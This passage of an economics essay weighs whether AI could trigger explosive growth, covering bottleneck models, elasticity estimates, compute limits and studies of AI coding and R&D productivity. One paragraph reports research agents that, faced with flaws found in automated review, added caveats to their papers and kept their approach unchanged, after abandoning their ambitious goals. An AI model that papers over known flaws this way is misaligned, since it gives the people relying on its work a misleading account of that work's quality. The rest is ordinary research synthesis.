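If a model can redesign its scaffold in seconds, it can complete thousands of rounds of improvement a day. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves, since better tools and instructions can only get so much out of the same model. A loop that only improves the scaffold may come close to meeting the first condition of his theorem, on time, but would fail the second, on capability. Loops that improve the model or its chips have far more room for improvement, but their rounds are too long. I think this mismatch between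 speed and room for improvement is a better reason to doubt singular growth than the length of any particular training run, which engineers may find ways to cut.

Better software can also shorten training without making the researchers think faster. If a new method halves the computation that training needs, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better model in the same time. A company that always chose the better model would gain more per round, but its rounds would not get shorter. Eth and Davidson considered a series of models that each sped up the training of the next. Ord notes that they didn't expect such improvements to continue indefinitely, and that training time would probably reach a lower limit.

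### Numbers, speed and the length of a round

Many human-speed minds can also shorten a round by dividing up the work that people now do. Any further time that faster minds would save depends on the steps that have to happen in order and on the length of the training run.

Suppose people need nine months to design a new model, and training it takes another three. One month of the design work consists of steps that must follow one another, and the rest can be divided among as many minds as anyone wants. With enough of Case B's human-speed minds, the design takes about one month and the whole round four. Case C's minds think ten times faster, so they finish the sequential steps in three days and the round in 3.1 months. If every round doubles software efficiency, it grows at these rates:

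| Length of training run | People | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2-fold a year | 8-fold | 15-fold |
| 1 month | 2.3-fold a year | 64-fold | 1,900-fold |

With a three-month training run, cheap copies at human speed raise growth from twofold to eightfold, and faster thinking nearly doubles that. With a one-month run, faster thinking matters far more, because the sequential design steps then make up half of each round in Case B. These rates would be lower if ideas got harder to find, since each round would then produce less than a doubling.

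Neither case can produce singular growth while the training run has a fixed length. Even minds a million times faster than human ones would have to wait three months for each result, and could raise growth only to 16-fold a year. Serial speed raises the growth rate during the explosion, by an amount that depends on work other than thinking.

### Capability, efficiency and output

None of these growth rates describes the economy, which is outside the scope of Ord's paper. Ord observes that Davidson and colleagues, among others, measure capability by the efficiency of AI software. In his view, they model an "efficiency explosion" and not, strictly speaking, an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound on progress in AI, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

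Some measures of capability can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI system learns to do a certain kind of task perfectly, the average time it works between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean that the system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be bad at learning from experience, or at work that nobody had thought to include.

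The economy also has feedback loops with their own generation times. Machines that build factories must finish one before it can produce parts for the next, so if construction takes a minimum time, output can't reach infinity through that loop either. But explosive growth only requires output to double every 2.6 years, and Binder arrived at a doubling time of 1.2 years without assuming that each generation of factories is built faster than the last.

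## Work and inputs that faster minds do not speed up

Fast minds still have to wait for training runs to finish and factories to be built. Work that machines can't do at all may limit economic growth even more than these delays, depending on how well people can get by with less of that work.

### When one task becomes free

Imagine an economy that makes only houses. It has two tasks, design and building, and does 100 units of each a year. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how far housebuilders shift from one to the other when prices change. If design becomes 10% cheaper relative to building, they use about 5% more design per hour of building when σ is 0.5, and about 20% more when σ is 2. With D for design and H for building, output is

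Y = (½ D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/H). Suppose AI makes design so abundant that D grows without limit. Then 1/D approaches zero, and output rises from 100 towards a limit of 2H, which is 200. Even perfect plans can therefore save at most half the building work in each house.

When σ is 2, the formula becomes Y = (½√D + ½√H)². A hundredfold increase in design now raises output about 30-fold, and output has no ceiling. The formula also gives some output when nobody builds anything. That makes no sense for houses, but it might for tasks that can replace each other, such as delivering letters and sending emails.

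| Design work | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 255,025 |
| Unlimited | 200 | no limit | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, the hundredfold increase also cuts design's share of spending from 50% to 1%, because its price falls much faster than its use grows. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, for whole industries in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve tend to grow.

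The ceiling is 200 if the designers do nothing once AI has taken over their work. If they all became builders, H would double and the ceiling would rise to 400, but output would still be limited.

### Automating one task after another

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply the same reasoning to an economy with many tasks, which machines gradually take over. They assume an elasticity (σ) below 1, so the tasks left to people limit output. But whenever machines take over a task, its workers move to the remaining ones. If σ is 0.5, halving the number of tasks left to people eventually quadruples output, because each remaining task has twice as many workers and half as many tasks limit output.

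If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a constant rate. This might explain how growth could stay steady despite extensive automation. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, people end up doing a vanishing share of tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

With σ at 0.5, growth of 3% a year requires the tasks left to people to halve about every 47 years. Growth of 30% requires them to halve about every five years, and the economy must also build enough machines to do the work. Both rates require machines that can do new tasks cheaply enough, but not machines that think faster than people. If machines never learn to do the last few tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them.

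Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI system that improves itself until it is infinitely productive at every cognitive task. If physical tasks are essential, which they regard as uncontroversial, output stays finite and the direct effect may be modest. The system could do far more by inventing better ways to do physical work, but the laws of nature would still set some limits. Computers have become roughly 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power stations, whose efficiency is limited by thermodynamics, have improved only modestly.

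All of this assumes that the elasticity σ is below 1. If it is exactly 1, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth could accelerate once machines did slightly more than half of all work.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs in American data that computers were becoming good enough substitutes for everything else. In his model, labour is constant and capital, which stands for computers and software, becomes 10% more productive every year. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, these improvements eventually stop mattering for growth. If it is 1.25, capital slowly takes nearly all income, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation stays constant. Wages, despite their tiny share of income, also grow faster and faster, reaching 200% a year after 80 years.

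Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model:

| If a singularity were approaching | What the data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between labour and capital would be above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth would be rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income would be rising | It rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Weakly positive |
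| Capital would be growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets would make up a rising share of capital | They did, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Weakly positive |
| Gains missing from the statistics would show up in industries that use computers | They did not do so broadly | Negative |

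He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity. Growth would pass that rate around 2100, give or take 20 years, if the trend in capital's share continued, but the trend in the make-up of capital implied that it was more than a century away.

Nordhaus also found that across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of spending, as Baumol would have expected. This shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on information technology, however, rose as its prices fell.

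Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* treats four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign. That is a little too harsh, since Nordhaus found the first one ambiguous. A larger problem is that the tests come from a period when computers helped people do their jobs but rarely replaced them. Nordhaus gives the example of pilots: going from two to one doubles the output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. We can learn little about the second change from decades of data on the first. Nordhaus himself saw no reason why the elasticity should stay constant. His results are good evidence that no singularity was under way by about 2015, but weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do whole jobs.

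### Weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can do huge calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

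(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI takes over all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, infinite productivity in all that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. GDP would rise by half with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75. Faster minds couldn't exceed these gains, because infinite productivity is the most that any improvement in speed, cost or number could achieve.

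These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose that machines and the remaining human work each account for another third of GDP, and everyone who worked at a computer moves into the remaining human work and does it equally well. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by 48% instead of less than a fifth. Once investment in machines had caught up, GDP would be about 2.7 times its original level. If that rise took 20 years, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth over that period, and then the boost would end.

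Human-speed machines that did every task could add more. With fixed technology, the economy of Case B machine workers grew 8.2% a year. Its output would reach 2.7 times the starting level after 13 years, then double over the next nine.

Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates also suggest that the range of tasks machines do matters more than how well they do each one. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving at that rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The 87% figure depends on when machines took over each task, and Jones and Tonetti got those dates by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". It also depends on σ, and falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

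### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run it with machines improving as they have across private business, and again with machines everywhere improving as fast as those in the computer industry. The outcome also depends on whether people's work ever runs out:

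| Tasks left to people | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Run out at some date | Growth explodes, but more than 75 years from now | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| Shrink towards zero but never run out | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| About 3% remain for ever | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth rises faster, then falls towards 0.5% a year |

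In the private-business runs, all three paths are nearly identical for 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the computer-industry runs, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is just under 10% by 2040. That starting rate is about twice what Jones and Tonetti take as the current trend, so these runs are not a forecast of the next few years. They regard the two settings as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them.

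The results depend heavily on how quickly machines take over new tasks. In the private-business runs, the tasks left to people initially shrink by 1.7% a year, a rate that would halve them in about 41 years. In the computer-industry runs, they shrink by 4% a year and would halve in 17 years. With σ at 0.3, halving these tasks eventually multiplies output by about 2.7, so for output to grow 30% a year, the tasks would have to halve roughly every four years.

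In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% growth by 2040 because he expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

The sceptics' historical rates may well be too slow for AI. In the past, engineers had to invent a separate machine for almost every task, whereas a system that could learn any office job would take over thousands of tasks at about the same time. The case for faster automation is weaker for physical work, because factories have to build each robot and would start from a small base. The halving every four years would also have to continue, because taking over half of all human tasks in four years and then stopping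 would produce a boom like the one above.

Serial speed has little effect on these rates. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine takes over a task when it can do the work more cheaply than a person. Going from Case A to Case B could therefore automate many tasks at once, but going from Case B to Case C wouldn't automate any more, because the work costs the same in both.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

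Bottlenecks in production may not last if research can find ways to automate the remaining tasks. But research has its own bottlenecks, and in AI research the most important may be the computing power needed for experiments.

Our model of AI improving its own software treated computing power as fixed and assumed that research effort rose in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead combine researchers and computing power with an elasticity of substitution. The condition for acceleration, with the stock of chips still fixed, then depends on that elasticity:

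- If it is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1 and computing accounts for half of research spending, r has to be above 2.
- If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to salaries, and the companies used far more computing per employee. An elasticity above 1 means that computing per employee rose by a larger percentage than its relative price fell, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. The estimate is 2.58.

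But researchers may need experiments near the scale of the largest current models, and those models have grown enormously. So Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of each experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each calculation got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest possible value. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

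Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The second depends on a very rough assumption. The only figure they had for research computing was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources.

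The first estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. The difference may hardly matter in practice. If labour and computing each account for half of research spending, an elasticity of 0.89 would let unlimited researchers raise research effort about 270-fold without more computing. With an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be only twofold, and with zero there would be none. How far the elasticity is below 1 can therefore matter more than whether it is below 1. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, which suggests another way around the limit.

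Researchers could also get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing that one full-scale test would use. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but show that a fixed saving in computing changes neither the elasticity nor the condition for acceleration. AI researchers would instead have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Companies could also move chips from training to research. At OpenAI's reported ratio, moving all of them would give a company four times as much computing for experiments, but it could do this only once and would have to stop training new models.

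### The return to better machine researchers

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, one of Aghion's co-authors, asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if its machines improved. In his model the answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly each task limits the whole. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and machines do a share m of the tasks and get C times as much done per dollar as people, the laboratory is faster than an all-human one by a factor of

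1 / (1 − m + m/√C)².

| Share of research tasks that machines do | 10 times as much done per dollar | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times faster | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Research speeds up more when machines do every task at a tenth of the human cost than when infinitely good machines do only half the tasks. The formula already accounts for the laboratory moving money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that still need people.

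Jones also derives a rule of thumb that a 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. If machines do half the tasks at the same cost as people, that share is half, so machines that are 10% better speed up research by about 5%. Once machines get 100 times as much done per dollar, their share of spending falls to 9%, and another 10% improvement adds less than 1%. A laboratory can therefore use its budget to estimate how much it would gain from machines that are better at the tasks machines already do.

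Jones took the idea of a "marginal return to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argued in 2024 that people should ask which other factors become limiting once very powerful AI makes intelligence abundant. Slow experiments, missing data and human institutions are likely candidates.

### Experiments and missing data

In Jones's formula, a laboratory can get more of any task done by spending more on it. But some steps take a fixed amount of time. A team developing a cancer drug has to identify a mutation, work out the structure of the protein involved, find a compound that acts on it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Faster minds could shorten much of the early work, but they couldn't make a patient's tumour respond sooner.

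Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and computer chips, which need physical tests, with software, where almost every stage of development happens inside a computer. An AI system can write, test and correct a program thousands of times without waiting for physical tests. Rapid progress in software is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI would speed up medicine.

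Simulation can replace some physical tests. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise have to determine in the laboratory. But a simulation needs data to learn from. If nobody has measured how a new class of drugs affects the liver over five years, a faster mind can't deduce the answer from existing data. It could suggest an earlier warning sign to measure, but researchers would have to check at least once that the sign predicts the five-year outcome.

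Many slow minds could also run more trials at once if the laboratory had enough money and patients. This would produce more results a year, but each trial would take just as long.

### Rules, habits and incentives

A discovery adds nothing to output until someone uses it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that ideas will still face barriers to implementation even if AI supplies millions of extra researchers. One early reader of Nordhaus's paper similarly noted that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity.

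A delay lowers output more when the economy is growing faster. If every new idea has to wait five years for approval and adoption, output at any given time is 14% lower than it would be without the wait when growth is 3% a year, and 73% lower when growth is 30%. The growth rate stays the same as long as researchers can build on ideas that are still waiting. If they can't, the wait adds to the generation time and slows growth too.

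People can change rules, unlike biology. A government could shorten an approval process or accept evidence from simulations, and a new company could adopt a technology without reorganising an old company. Faster AI might prepare paperwork, but it wouldn't make voters, courts or regulators agree sooner. Some of the delay also has a purpose, since safety trials exist to catch harms nobody predicted.

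Very fast innovation could also weaken the incentive to innovate. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If machines finish their step almost instantly, a rival's better product may replace each new one before its inventors earn anything from it. People would then stop investing in the second step, and growth would fade. This result holds only if the second step still needs people and inventors have no other reward, such as a public prize.

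### Finding the bottleneck

We can test what limits a piece of work by asking what would happen if one input doubled while the others stayed the same. If output would barely change, something else is the bottleneck. Prices also help identify it. When an input gets cheaper and its share of spending falls, it probably can't replace much of the other inputs, and those whose share is growing are worth examining as possible bottlenecks.

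| What holds the work up | Signs of it | What would ease it | Advantage of Case C over Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task that only people can do | Pay for that task rises as other work gets cheaper | More capable machines, or workers who move into the task | None |
| Too little equipment | Prices rise and queues grow, but more money eventually buys more capacity | Investment, or better use of what exists | None |
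| A test that takes a fixed time | Paying more does not bring the result forward | Shorter, smaller or simulated tests | None during the test |
| A long chain of reasoning | Equipment stands idle while someone thinks | Faster minds | Up to tenfold |
| Approval or adoption | Finished designs go unused | New rules or new companies | Little |

Easing one bottleneck often exposes the next, so the answer can change within a single project. Suppose a company with Case A's machine workers is developing a battery. Sequential reasoning takes 10 months, tests take another 10, and approval and factory preparation take 20. The reasoning and the tests cost $1 million each.

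In Case B, the reasoning costs $100,000. The project still takes 40 months, but its total cost falls from $2 million to $1.1 million, so the same budget pays for 1.8 times as many projects. In Case C, each project costs the same as in Case B but takes 31 months, because the reasoning takes one month instead of ten. The benefit of cheaper minds depends on the share of a project's budget spent on reasoning, while the benefit of faster minds depends on the share of its time that reasoning takes.

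If a one-month, $100,000 simulation could replace the tests, the project would take 31 months in Case B and 22 in Case C, and would cost $200,000 in both. The same budget would then pay for ten times as many projects as in Case A, and approval and the factory would take up most of the remaining time. Minds a thousand times faster than those in Case C would shorten the project by less than another month.

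## What faster AI work has done to output so far

Software is the best place to check how much of a gain in one task reaches the finished product, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record the date of every stage of the work. A developer saves small changes as commits, submits a batch of them as a pull request for colleagues to review, and eventually packages the result as a release that people can install.

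### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI privately. The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three, the gain shrinks at every stage:

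| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as high |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues blame the human work that remains at the later stages. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between one stage's output and the human effort at the next is 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

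Suppose that writing code makes up half the cost of a release, the other half of the work stays as it was, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. Raising the amount of coding 2.8-fold then raises releases by 24%, and raising it without limit would raise them by only 26%. (This is a rough version of Demirer's model, which has several stages in a row.) Programmers who were a thousand times faster than today's agents, or who cost nothing, could therefore add at most another two percentage points. Agents that could also review and release the code would add far more.

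More releases don't necessarily mean more value, either. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four large marketplaces. Since mid-2025, new releases have risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less so in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the four, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

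These figures leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies that do such work, using records up to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after a company introduced coding agents. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features showed no statistically significant change. Pull requests took 49% longer to get through review, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often.

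### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests written per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.31-fold. Both figures include the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect, which compares each developer with coworkers in the same month, was a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who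 hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The gain from using AI seemed to grow over time. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and, by one estimate, had doubled after nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

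Reviewers couldn't keep up, because pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company responded by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, wouldn't appear in these records. Nor did He and colleagues measure what the extra code accomplished.

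This is roughly the process that Aghion and colleagues modelled, in which machines take over one task after another. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to about $19. Part of the increase probably came from developers who switched from Cursor, whose cost the figures leave out. Nineteen dollars is still little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, but spending per pull request rose while AI of a given ability was getting cheaper.

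The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### What controlled trials have found

The most productive developers may choose to use AI more, so comparisons like these can't easily show how much AI helps. Randomised trials avoid that problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports early trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, in which a randomly chosen group got AI autocomplete tools. Developers with the tools completed about 26% more tasks, but the standard error was ten percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

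METR found the opposite in the first half of 2025, when tasks took developers 19% longer if they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The difference between new and old code at He's company may explain part of the conflict, because METR's developers worked on large, mature projects they knew well.

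METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and this time they finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster with AI, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Trials like this become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

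METR then compared two models instead, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot didn't measure how either group would have done without AI. It also used a task with a clear score, the kind of task AI tends to do best.

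The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) describes studies across the field as hard to compare for this reason. Epoch AI also warns against counting the hours engineers would need to reproduce AI's output as hours saved. This overstates the savings, because without AI engineers would build less or build something else. Nobody would have attempted the Bun port by hand, for example.

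### AI research

Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported the figure itself and says human review has become its bottleneck.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, because the developers in Demirer's study wrote 17 times as many lines but produced only 30% more releases.

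In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, which it couldn't look up, to research on its own. It had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

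Neither speed nor cost limited the agents, which finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their AI budgets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, then tested ideas on small or artificial data sets. Dozens of rounds of automated review identified many of the flaws, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

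Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Better models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with some of them.

AI agents that can't run a project alone can still help people make faster progress. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup.

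METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower, at least 1.5-fold in September and about 1.7-fold shortly afterwards, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Greenblatt, who thinks full automation could speed research up about twentyfold, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

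In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees are right, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, a company that did 45% of its work 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old pace, would work 1.7 times as fast overall.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models. METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress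 before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

Even a true doubling wouldn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. The acceleration at Anthropic happened while its training compute was still growing, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the feedback at 9% a point, below the 15% needed. A one-off boost from AI assistance would look the same at first whether r is 1.2 or 0.8.

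### The wider economy

None of this is visible in world growth, which is still close to 3% a year, and we shouldn't expect it to be. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if AI had raised the value of all of it by 30%, the same as the increase in releases, GDP would be 0.6% higher. Spread over four years, that would add 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. The International Monetary Fund forecasts a fall in world growth of 0.4 points in 2026, more than twice as much. The estimate would be higher if it included what other industries do with better software, and lower if it accounted for the evidence that much of the new software goes unused.

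AI adoption is deepest in software development, where output is easiest to count. More than 70% of developers surveyed in 2026 used AI daily, and 95% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's study had introduced coding agents. Use is much patchier elsewhere. In its Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude, Anthropic found over 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations, and most of those involved coding. Use also differed greatly between countries.

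Economists have seen large technical gains with little growth before. Some compare AI with the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Demirer and colleagues put more weight on the stages of work that people still do because AI hasn't reached them. The first explanation implies that growth will come once businesses adapt, while the second implies that it won't come until machines can do more of the work.

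Investment can have the opposite effect, making AI look more productive than it is. A new data centre counts towards GDP in the year it is built, whether or not its chips ever do useful work. A building boom could therefore raise growth for several years without any of the feedback that drives growth in the models.

### What each model would lead us to expect by now

| Model | Expected while AI does only part of the work | Later evidence in its favour |
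|---|---|---|
| Building machine workers | Slightly higher output, because machines still need people beside them | Output doubles when machines double, with no extra people |
| More minds, more ideas | No lasting rise in growth | Growth keeps rising as machines take over more than half of all work |
| AI improving its own software | Faster progress in AI, with little effect on GDP | Progress keeps speeding up with a fixed staff and fixed chips |
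| Bottlenecks | Large gains in some tasks, small ones in finished output | The remaining human work takes a growing share of spending even as AI improves |

The evidence so far fits the second column in every row. In the model of ideas, if machines did 5% of all human work, the share of income going to reproducible inputs would rise from 0.35 to about 0.38, and growth would accelerate only if λ/β were above 0.62. Bloom and colleagues' estimate is 0.32, so growth wouldn't accelerate. The result today is the same whether or not machines will eventually do all human work.

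The most specific prediction comes from the bottleneck model, and Demirer's results match it closely. But those results come from tools that mostly wrote code. Once the company in He's study let AI review code as well, people no longer limited the company's output in the same way. Economists can't use an elasticity measured while machines do one stage of the work to predict how soon machines will do the others.

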